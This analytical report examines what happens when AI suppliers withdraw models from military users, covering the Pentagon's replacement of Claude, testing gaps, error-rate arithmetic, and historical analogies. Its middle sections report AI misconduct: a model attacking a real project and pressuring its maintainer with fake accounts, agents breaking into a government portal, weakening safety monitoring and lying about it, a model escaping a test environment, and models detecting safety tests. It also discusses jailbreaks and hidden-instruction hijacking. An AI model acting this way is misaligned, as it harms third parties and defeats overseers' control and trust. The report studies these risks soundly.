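Chinese models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Neo Research found that a three-year-old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research also found that Chinese models increasingly recognize when they are in a safety test. Even the better results could therefore overstate a model's safety, if it behaves well only when it detects a test.

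### Grok in government

The Pentagon added Grok to its AI platform in 2026. xAI, which develops Grok, apologized for the chatbot's antisemitic posts of July 2025, some of which praised Hitler. It blamed outdated instructions that had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X, not the underlying model. In January 2026 users got Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including minors, and xAI restricted its image editing.

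Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned xAI's Pentagon contract in a September 2025 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, citing Grok's offensive posts and misinformation. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, considered Grok sycophantic and too easy to corrupt with faulty or biased data. Hegseth, by contrast, had said in a January speech that his department would judge models on their accuracy and usefulness to its missions, without ideological limits on lawful military use.

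The incidents on X are weak evidence about a government version, which can have different instructions and no connection to the network's posts. The officials' concern about sycophancy is more relevant. If an analyst already suspects that a building is a weapons store, a sycophantic model may stress whatever supports that belief, and the analyst will mistake this for independent confirmation. Evaluators could test for this by giving the model the same evidence several times, changing only the opinion the analyst states, and checking whether the model's conclusion changes.

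### Misconduct by the most capable models

Keeping a frontier model does not avoid alignment problems. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI cybersecurity test, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, and reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", although it had rated Mythos 5's misaligned behavior as low when it released the model in June.

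When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Asking a model about its values is evidently a poor way to predict what it will do during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside one.

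By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. ABC News later reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested the agents might simply have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

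Kimi K3, a Chinese model, escaped from a British government test environment, according to findings by the US security firm Frontier Security reported in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The newspaper also reports similar breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The companies and testers have not said how many comparable tasks passed without trouble, so we can't use these incidents to calculate how often breaches occur or to determine whether a user refused by one model would move to a better or worse behaved one.

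### Why a weaker model can be safer in one respect

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. In October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

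A less capable substitute may be safer even when it is less aligned, if its limited ability keeps the danger low. It may try to do forbidden things more often but fail at most of them. However, a less capable model can also misread more evidence, and outsiders can control it more easily if it was poorly trained to resist hijacking. Switching can therefore reduce the harm a model does on its own initiative while increasing the harm from mistakes and attacks.

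Suppose a frontier agent handles 10,000 tasks, tries something its user has not authorized in 10 of them and succeeds in 8. A substitute given the same tasks tries in 20 and succeeds in 4. It behaves worse but carries out half as many unauthorized acts. Now suppose that 1,000 of the tasks include a document with hidden instructions, which the frontier agent follows 1 percent of the time and the substitute 12 percent. Outsiders would then hijack the frontier agent 10 times and the substitute 120 times.

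| Planted documents | Frontier agent, total incidents | Substitute, total incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 124 |

If every incident does equal harm, the frontier agent is safer once there are more than about 36 planted documents. An office that handles only its own files might be better off with the substitute, but a unit that reads an enemy's messages probably would not be. In practice the harm would not be equal, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it misbehaves or when an attacker takes it over.

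Limited ability may not remain a safeguard for long. A user who loses access to the latest frontier model can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched Mythos 5, the model that attacked a real project in July, on AISI's simulated networks. METR's reasoning provides little reassurance about such a substitute, whose developer may know even less about its alignment.

### Who can see misuse and withdraw the model

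Switching can also change who oversees the model. The table shows the usual position, although contracts and settings vary.

| Arrangement | Who can see misuse | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by its supplier | The supplier and the user's organization | The supplier |
| Vendor model on a classified network | The user's organization | The user's organization |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | The user's organization | The user's organization |

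The supplier of a hosted model can block requests, examine suspicious activity and close an account. It can also shut the model down for everyone, as Anthropic did under the June 2026 export controls. But METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version of the company's risk report. OpenAI's agents also weakened some of OpenAI's monitoring.

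A supplier may have almost no oversight of its model on a classified network. Anthropic, for example, could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor shut Claude down. If OpenAI, Google and xAI supply their models on similar terms, replacing Claude with one of theirs means relying on a different developer's alignment training, but it doesn't reduce outside monitoring, because Anthropic could do almost none.

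Moving from a hosted model to a local open-weight one removes much more oversight, because no supplier can withdraw the model and, as AISI points out, users can remove its safeguards. Even if a hospital deleted its own copy, nobody could delete one that a dishonest employee had taken home. Running the model on a hosting company's computers would restore some outside control, although the company might not look at what its customers ask.

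Running a model locally keeps sensitive data away from a supplier and can make the model easier to inspect, since many open-weight models let users read their reasoning. Booz Allen's testers read MiniMax's reasoning and found it citing its rule against military work, but they had less to inspect with Claude and Qwen. Running a model locally doesn't make the code it writes any safer, though, because a flaw stays in the program wherever someone installs it.

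Differences in oversight also distort the public record of incidents. OpenAI could report its agents' misconduct because it could examine their actions. If a locally run model broke into another company's system, its user might not notice or might have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer would probably never hear of it. The larger number of published incidents at American companies is therefore poor evidence that their models behave worse than open-weight substitutes.

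## Retesting a replacement and relearning its errors

Engineers can swap one AI model for another on a classified network in minutes, according to Scientific American. The people who relied on the old model need much longer to learn what the new one gets wrong, and until they do, they may miss more of its mistakes. A switch can therefore do harm even when the new model is just as accurate as the old one.

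### The work a switch involves

Shortly before the Pentagon excluded Claude, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*) that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. Operators would then have to check that the replacement worked as the military expected.

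Moving the data can be hard because each company's models run best on particular clouds. A defense official told Defense One that Claude reached the classified networks first partly because it was easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud program. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft.

Staff also have to rewrite their prompts. An instruction that works around one model's weakness may do nothing for another. In the nuclear games, changing the language of a prompt made some models more cautious but hardly affected GPT-5.2. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes at the department can be "excruciating" and even installing Microsoft Office takes months. A new model also has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system.

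Defense One's sources thought it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful model onto the classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability. Full removal took about seven months. The department was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude, and it can't retest uses it hasn't identified.

ChatGPT's addition to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, gives a rough idea of how long approval takes when a new tool isn't replacing an old one. OpenAI announced the plan on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In mid-June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that it was weeks away. Staff got access on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement.

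In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon set a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). One argument for moving this quickly is safety. If a new model would cut a unit's mistakes from 14 a month to 7, each month of testing allows 7 avoidable mistakes. But without testing, the unit doesn't know whether the new model will make 7 mistakes a month or 20.

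### Which testing rules apply

The US military distinguishes developmental testing, which checks a system while engineers are still building it, from operational testing, which checks whether it works for its real users in realistic conditions. A replacement model mainly needs operational testing, since the supplier has already built it and the question is how it performs in an intelligence unit.

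The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets detailed rules for operational tests of AI. Testers must evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its users. They need test cases the developers have never seen, including unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. They also have to measure how often the system does its task correctly and how often it does something unintended.

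The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. If it did, a unit replacing Claude could have used its rules almost unchanged. The department planned to extend the manual to generative AI once test procedures had matured. The manual would probably cover Maven's computer vision, but it would not cover the language model that answers analysts' questions.

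Broader Department of Defense rules may still apply. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of systems and services that the department buys through its main acquisition process. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on earlier tests. But without specific procedures for language models, two offices could test the same replacement very differently, or one could do little more than a security review.

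Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also made it easier to skip tests. His January strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, presumably including those in a department manual. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". The strategy does call for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days. That feedback can quickly show that a model is slow or refuses requests, but it will miss errors that operators don't notice.

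The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much staff use an AI system and how it affects their missions. Usage is a poor measure of accuracy, because people may use a model more after they stop checking its output.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 1, 2027, and to assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The Pentagon finished replacing Claude about eight months before the first of these deadlines. The law counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a tool used by a 40-person targeting cell would not have to be assessed, however serious its mistakes.

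Similarly, intelligence agencies must now track how well their AI systems work and set testing standards for common uses, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the department set procedures for quickly fielding systems, including those that help select targets, after a significant change to their models. The department would also have to require testing and training in proportion to the risk. The bill would write the 30-day goal into law for the department's shared AI platforms, but deployments would still have to comply with existing testing rules.

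### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. He said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of new systems, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. Its figures for the office's teams add up to 89 authorized civilian positions before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Accounts of the starting point differ. A letter from Democratic critics, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the same audit for a drop from 126 positions to 30, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports that the office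 lost nearly 100 civilian posts.

The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

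The office oversees weapon programs, so it might not have tested a chatbot's replacement even when fully staffed. Its cyber assessment team had also grown back from 5 positions to 9 by January, one fewer than before the cuts. The main loss for AI is probably expertise. The office wrote the manual, which doesn't cover language models, and someone with operational testing experience has to write the missing procedures.

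By July 31, 2026, the department had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from Warren's office. The Pentagon has not published an evaluation of the models that took over Claude's classified work. The closest public government evidence is the set of GPT-5.5 scores in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, and no people reviewed the answers in those tests.

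### How operators' checking changes the error rate

The residual error rate depends on both the model and the people reviewing its output. If the model is wrong in a share e of cases and operators catch a share d of those errors, then

residual error = e(1 − d)

| | Model's error rate (e) | Share of errors caught (d) | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| Model B | 5% | 60% | 2% |
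| Model B, once its visible faults make staff more careful | 5% | 75% | 1.25% |

The first two rows give the residual error rates used in the earlier worked example. In that example, A led to 14 errors a month, B to 20 and unaided staff to 10, so refusing A raised the number of errors if more than 40 percent of the work moved to B and staff did the rest unaided. In the third row, B makes two and a half times as many mistakes as A, but staff catch enough of them that B leads to 12.5 errors per 1,000 decisions, compared with 14 for A. Refusing A therefore reduces errors however much of the work moves to B. B leads to fewer errors than A whenever staff catch more than 72 percent of B's mistakes.

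That result depends on staff being able to notice B's errors. After researchers altered the military model to refuse less, its reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so users had little to warn them. If staff caught only 30 percent of B's errors, as they do with A's, the residual error rate would be 3.5 percent.

Suspicion also has a price that the formula leaves out, because wary staff sometimes overrule correct answers. If they wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs, the full rate is

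e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose staff who catch 75 percent of B's errors also wrongly change 1 percent of its correct answers. The error rate after checking then rises from 1.25 to 2.2 percent. If staff using A never overrule a correct answer, B loses its advantage once staff using B wrongly change about one in 630 of its correct answers. More careful checking also takes time, which a unit choosing targets during a war may not have.

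### Learning where a new model fails

Operators who use a model for months learn which prompts it handles badly and which answers need checking. Much of that knowledge is useless with a different model. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages" of the move away from Claude. Staff might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

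Suppose the old model makes 20 errors in 1,000 summaries, 12 of them mixed-up place names. Analysts have learned to check the names and catch 6 of those errors but none of the others, so they catch 30 percent overall and 14 errors remain. The replacement also makes 20 errors, but 18 are wrong dates and only 2 are place names. The analysts keep checking the names, catch one error there, and happen to notice one wrong date. They now catch only 10 percent, and 18 errors remain. At that catch rate, the replacement would need a raw error rate of about 1.56 percent instead of 2 percent to match the old result on its first day.

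According to Scientific American, the switch affects power users most, because they built the most customized workflows and knew the old model's weaknesses best. A novice has less to unlearn but also less practice at spotting any model's mistakes.

Kahn was making a prediction, and the opposite could happen. Staff may distrust an unfamiliar model at first and check it more closely than the old one. The risk would then come later, after weeks of good answers had made them relax.

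### Experiments on how people check AI

Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people check a better AI less. He randomly assigned AIs of different quality to 181 professional recruiters, who each used one to help judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate judgments than those with the weaker one. Those with the weaker AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and got better at working with it. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

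This is the best evidence that the case in the third row of the table could happen in practice. But it doesn't follow that armed forces should prefer weaker models. Unlike a recruiter, who can read a résumé unaided, an analyst may have no independent way to check a summary of a thousand intercepted messages. When checking is that hard, extra effort may not catch many more errors.

Kahn had studied automation bias before the dispute. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Confidence, task difficulty and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how much people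 relied on the advice.

The study supports training staff well beyond the basics, since a short introduction might move people from distrust to overconfidence. This risk could matter for a platform like GenAI.mil, which opened AI to a very large workforce. But the study measured general knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show whether an expert on Claude would be cautious or overconfident with ChatGPT. The participants were also members of the public, who may be less careful than officers trained to identify aircraft.

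*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content such as text. Combinations tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

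One likely reason is that people who know a task well can tell when the machine is wrong. An experienced imagery analyst might therefore lose little when a weaker model replaces a stronger one, because the analyst can catch many of the extra errors. Someone who relies on the model to translate a language they don't speak can't do this. The average also suggests that armed forces should not assume human review will remove most of a model's errors.

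None of these three studies was designed to follow trained analysts through a change of model. An armed force could measure the effect itself, but a good test would take a lot of work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, testers would need about 600 cases per model to tell a 2 percent error rate from a 5 percent one, and about 7,300 to tell a residual error rate of 1.4 percent from one of 2 percent. People would have to review all 7,300 cases, which at five minutes each would take about 600 hours of staff time for each model.

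Testers can save time by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the reviewers catch. About 150 planted errors in each group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 75 percent. But reviewers who found a mistake in every third document would soon start checking harder than usual. If a realistic 5 percent of documents contained planted errors, each group would need 3,000 documents to include 150 of them.

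### Making models easier to replace

The simplest way to prepare for losing a model is to have others ready. GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models on one platform, so staff who lose one can open another the same day. They still need to know which tasks the others do well, and someone has to keep testing all three as the companies update them. In the table, a hypothetical office has five kinds of task and runs one acceptance test for each whenever a model changes.

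| Arrangement | Acceptance tests per year |
|---|---|
| One model, unchanged for a year | 5 |
| One model, new version every two months | 30 |
| Three models, each with a new version every two months | 90 |

Keeping one version for a year takes the least testing and lets operators learn its faults thoroughly. But the model ages, which can reduce accuracy more than changing supplier would. A less expensive compromise is to test one main model on every task and a single reserve on only the most dangerous ones.

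Agencies can share some of the work. Section 1533 requires a procedure that lets the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, and the House draft would let offices reuse parts of earlier security approvals. Sharing saves the most effort on security, because the same model on the same cloud has much the same weaknesses. It saves less on accuracy, because a model that summarizes supply reports well may still misread intercepted messages.

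Wei and Shu propose that the state keep control of the whole process and treat each company's model as a replaceable part. Government software would record where the data came from, send each task to a model, and convert the answers into a common format. It would also apply the rules on what needs human review, and no action could go ahead without an authorized person's approval. If a supplier withdrew its model, the government would send the same tasks to another model or fall back on a reduced service. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew, or failed certification.

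The Department of War's strategy includes part of this idea. The department told program managers to require designs with components that other companies can replace without the main contractor's help.

Such a design should make it quicker to reconnect data and rewrite software, but it requires additional tests. Testers have to check the government's software, then each model through it, and then the complete system with its operators. With three models and a fallback mode without AI, an office with five kinds of task would start with 20 combinations to test instead of 5. Staff would also need to practice using the fallback mode regularly, or they might be slow and make mistakes when they had to use it. The common format could also hide useful warnings, for instance if it removed a model's comment that a photograph was blurred.

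The logs in Wei and Shu's design would record the model, its version, the prompt, any human intervention and the outcome. An office replacing its model could use them to see which errors its staff caught with the old one, and to build test cases for the new one from its own work. Errors nobody caught would appear in the logs only if someone later discovered them.

An office can also run two models on the same cases and have people closely review those where the models disagree. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, model A makes 20 errors and model B makes 50. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 1 case and they disagree in about 68. If B shares half of A's errors, both are wrong in 10 cases and they disagree in 50. Assuming people resolve every disagreement correctly, about 1 error remains when the errors are unrelated and 10 remain when B shares half of A's, compared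 with 14 when staff review A alone. Different companies' models share many mistakes, so the number of remaining errors may be closer to 10. The office would also have to test and run both models, and measure how often they fail together.

Running two models side by side is also a good way to switch. Analysts could keep relying on the old model for a few weeks while they study the cases where the new one disagrees, so that they learn the new model's weaknesses before they depend on it. The Pentagon had the chance to do this because Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the phase-out. A supplier that decides to refuse a user can make the switch safer by giving notice and keeping the old model available while staff test its replacement.

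## Earlier restrictions that sent users to substitutes

AI companies began refusing military and security users so recently that nobody has yet seen the long-run effects. Researchers could observe what users turned to after three older restrictions: US limits on exporting armed drones, US limits on exporting strong encryption, and a drug company's redesign of a painkiller that many people misused.

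### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement among 35 countries, created in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. It also covers drones that can fly more than 300 kilometers and carry more than 500 kilograms, and its members apply a strong presumption against exporting them. By 2018 the United States had approved armed drone exports only to Britain, Italy and France, according to political scientists Michael Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz, writing for Good Authority.

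The Obama administration refused to sell armed or advanced unarmed drones to Jordan, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates, and all three then bought armed drones from China, as did Saudi Arabia. Jordan had asked for the American Predator XP in 2015, and the Middle East Institute says Washington gave no reason for refusing. In May 2018 Jordan's air force displayed its Chinese-built drones at a military exhibition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. US policy had assumed that other countries, especially those that regularly abused human rights, could not get armed drones if the United States withheld them, but by 2018 about 20 countries had them, including Iran, Egypt, Uzbekistan and Burma.

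RUSI found that the buyers of Chinese drones all considered American drones better, both in performance and in how well they worked with intelligence systems, but China delivered faster and charged less. This is only the buyers' opinion of performance, and comparing the harm would require records of crashes and mistaken strikes.

Buyers of Chinese drones also faced fewer restrictions on how they used them. In *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020, reprinted in Al Majalla), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann note that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates used drones in deadly attacks in Yemen and Libya. They explain that buyers of American drones had to promise to obey international law and not to use unlawful force against their own people. The United States could cut off spare parts and ammunition if buyers broke the rules. The same countries might therefore have killed fewer civilians with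 American drones, but only if the United States had been willing to enforce its conditions against an ally at war.

It is harder to establish that American refusals caused the Chinese sales. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, analyzed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that security threats such as terrorism did not fully explain it. A country's type of government also mattered. Horowitz and Schwartz had earlier found that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after 2010, and that 11 countries had bought them from China. This is consistent with China supplying customers the United States would not. But some of the 11 may have preferred the Chinese price anyway, and some may never have asked the United States. Refused countries that went without drones also attract less attention than those that found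 another seller, so the purchases by Jordan, Iraq and the Emirates do not show that every refused country switched.

If any country went without drones or waited several years for them, that counts in favor of the restriction. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that the spread of drones has made civil wars longer and deadlier. If they are right, American drones would also have added to the harm.

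The restriction also seems to have helped China improve its drones. China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, and its manufacturers used lessons from those customers to improve their products, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. The Washington Institute says some partners that the US had refused worked with China to make drones themselves.

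The United States has since loosened its policy several times. In 2018 it let companies sell some drones directly to foreign governments and stopped counting drones with laser target designators as armed. *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) described a plan to reinterpret the regime's rules without the other members' agreement. Another reinterpretation, in September 2025, would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, according to a Reuters report cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. By then China had spent years building defense ties with the countries the United States had refused.

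The closest AI equivalent would be an American company refusing to supply a foreign army whose only alternative was a Chinese model. The Pentagon's case was different because it already had contracts with three American rivals. A drone's maker also keeps some control after the sale, because the buyer needs parts and ammunition, while nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. But a Chinese developer learns little from an army that runs its open-weight model offline, so refusing that army would do less to improve the substitute than refusing to sell it drones would.

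### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption in exported software, so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. For secure websites, this meant a cap of 512 bits on keys for RSA, a common encryption method, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*. Anyone who can factor the large number in an RSA key into its two primes can break the encryption, and shorter keys make the factoring much easier.

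American companies complied by building a weak "export-grade" mode into their products. By 2000 the rules had changed and browsers could use stronger keys, but many web servers kept the old mode, which did no harm as long as nobody requested it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which works as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
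3. A server that still supports the old mode replies with a 512-bit key.
4. A browser with a particular flaw accepts the key, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic.

Threatpost reports that breaking a key cost around $100 and that 37 percent of servers still supported export-grade RSA that month. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues scanned the internet daily and also put the share at more than a third. Infosec Institute's *The FREAK Vulnerability* quotes a wider range from the cryptographer Matthew Green, from 5.2 to 36.7 percent of 14 million sites. Most of the vulnerable sites seemed to belong to networks that deliver web pages for other companies. The National Security Agency's website was also vulnerable.

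Later in 2015, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, a similar attack on another method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two computers use this method to agree on a secret key, starting from a large prime number that need not be secret. Many servers used the same prime, so the researchers could do most of the computation in advance. After a week of computing for one 512-bit prime, they needed about a minute to break any connection that used it. The paper reports that 82 percent of vulnerable servers used that prime, which exposed 7 percent of the million most popular secure websites.

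Adrian and colleagues also warned about longer, 1024-bit primes, estimating that a government could break the most common one and eavesdrop on 18 percent of those websites. That weakness did not come from the export-grade mode, so it should not count as a harm caused by the 512-bit limit.

These percentages measure the share of sites that were exposed, not the number of attacks. The benefit is just as hard to measure, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they learned from weak foreign encryption. But a rule aimed at foreigners still left Americans exposed about 15 years after it ended.

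An AI supplier could create a similar weakness by sending blocked requests to an older model. Someone might hide a paragraph about malware in a document so that, when an analyst asks a model about the document, the filter sends the request to an older model that is easier to hijack. This is only a possibility, and it is less serious than FREAK for two reasons. Anthropic tells users when its filter changes the model, while FREAK's victims saw nothing unusual. A supplier can also retire a model on its own servers, whereas export-grade encryption was installed on millions of computers belonging to other people.

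Open-weight models persist in the same way. But while an attacker could switch on a server's export-grade mode from outside, an old model on an office's computers does nothing until someone runs it.

### The redesign of OxyContin

OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. People could crush the pill and snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original version without public notice and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. The change resembles a contract limit or a safety filter because it made misuse harder, while patients who swallowed the pill whole still got pain relief.

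The redesign reduced the misuse it targeted. In a national survey, OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration agreed in 2020 that the new pill seemed to have cut snorting and injecting, but found no clear evidence that it had reduced overdoses.

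One explanation is that users switched to heroin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) cites a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third had moved to heroin. Only 3 percent said they had stopped misusing drugs.

Alpert and colleagues compared changes in heroin deaths across states, because the new pill should have had the largest effect where the most people had misused the old one. A national comparison of deaths before and after 2010 would not have isolated that effect, since much else changed around then, including a police crackdown on Florida clinics that sold opioids freely. Suppose heroin deaths rise from 1 to 4 per 100,000 people in high-misuse states and from 1 to 2 in low-misuse states. National trends could explain a rise of 1 in both groups, which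 leaves an extra rise of 2 in the high-misuse states that the redesign may have caused.

Before OxyContin was redesigned in 2010, heroin deaths were nearly the same in states with higher and lower OxyContin misuse. Afterward, they rose faster in the states where misuse had been higher. Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80 percent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the redesign. They found no net change in total overdose deaths, because the increase in heroin deaths largely offset the drop in other opioid deaths.

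In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month from 2009 to 2011 to see when the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed. The best fit was September 2010, a month after the switch to the new formula. They conclude that each opioid death prevented led to one heroin death. Their test doesn't fully support this, because it found no clear change in combined opioid and heroin deaths but could have missed a small one.

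### The dispute over generic pills

From 2006 to 2012, OxyContin made up only 3 percent of oxycodone pills, or about 20 percent of oxycodone by strength. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used newly released sales records to separate OxyContin from generic versions, which people could still crush. They estimate that in cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic pills replaced 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone, rather than OxyContin, had been common. When Zhang and Guth left generic pills out of their analysis, they got the same result as the earlier studies.

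Their sales data are better, but their measure of generic misuse is indirect. The national survey did not ask about generic oxycodone, so they used answers about Percocet and two similar brands, reasoning that people call generic pills "percs". The earlier studies also provide a partial answer. Alpert and colleagues found that misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not.

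Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, cast further doubt on OxyContin's role. In West Virginia, the shift toward deaths from illegal opioids fitted the 2011 start of the decline in all prescription pill shipments better than it fitted the date of OxyContin's redesign. The evidence covers only one state, and the redesign date fitted only somewhat worse.

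| Study | Main substitute | Effect of the redesign on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and colleagues | Heroin | No net change in overdose deaths |
| Evans and colleagues | Heroin | No detectable change in combined opioid and heroin deaths |
| Zhang and Guth | Generic oxycodone | No effect on opioid or heroin deaths |
| Powell and Pacula | Heroin, then fentanyl | 11.6 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people by 2017 |

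Powell and Pacula (2021) cover a longer period in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*. They estimate that the redesign added only 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. They argue that new customers then helped the illegal market grow, and that dealers began mixing in fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. Cocaine users also died, because some of their supply contained fentanyl. The 11.6 figure is uncertain because it compares the country with a hypothetical one where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no real state was close to that.

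The comparison with AI is weakest on addiction. A dependent user will accept a dangerous substitute to avoid withdrawal, while an intelligence unit can go back to manual work if its commander tolerates the delay. The method of comparing states would apply better to AI. The Pentagon could compare units that had relied heavily on Claude with units that had hardly used it, before and after its removal, if it had recorded their mistakes.

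### Where the restriction seems to have worked

The best evidence that a restriction can reduce harm also comes from OxyContin. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by whether their oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were above or below the median before the redesign. They took a high number of heroin deaths as a sign that heroin was easy to buy. In three of the groups, combined opioid and heroin deaths grew more slowly after the redesign. In the fourth group, where both drugs had been common, they grew slightly faster.

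The most useful comparison is between the two groups with high oxycodone use, because Purdue changed the same pill in the same month in both, but heroin was easier to find in one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large between the groups only about one time in 70. This suggests that the redesign prevented some deaths where people could not easily replace the old pill with heroin.

The benefit was modest, since deaths grew more slowly but did not necessarily fall. These estimates also stop at the end of 2012, and states with little heroin may have differed in other ways that affected deaths. Powell and Pacula's later estimates combine states with a lot of heroin and states with little, so they do not show whether the benefit lasted.

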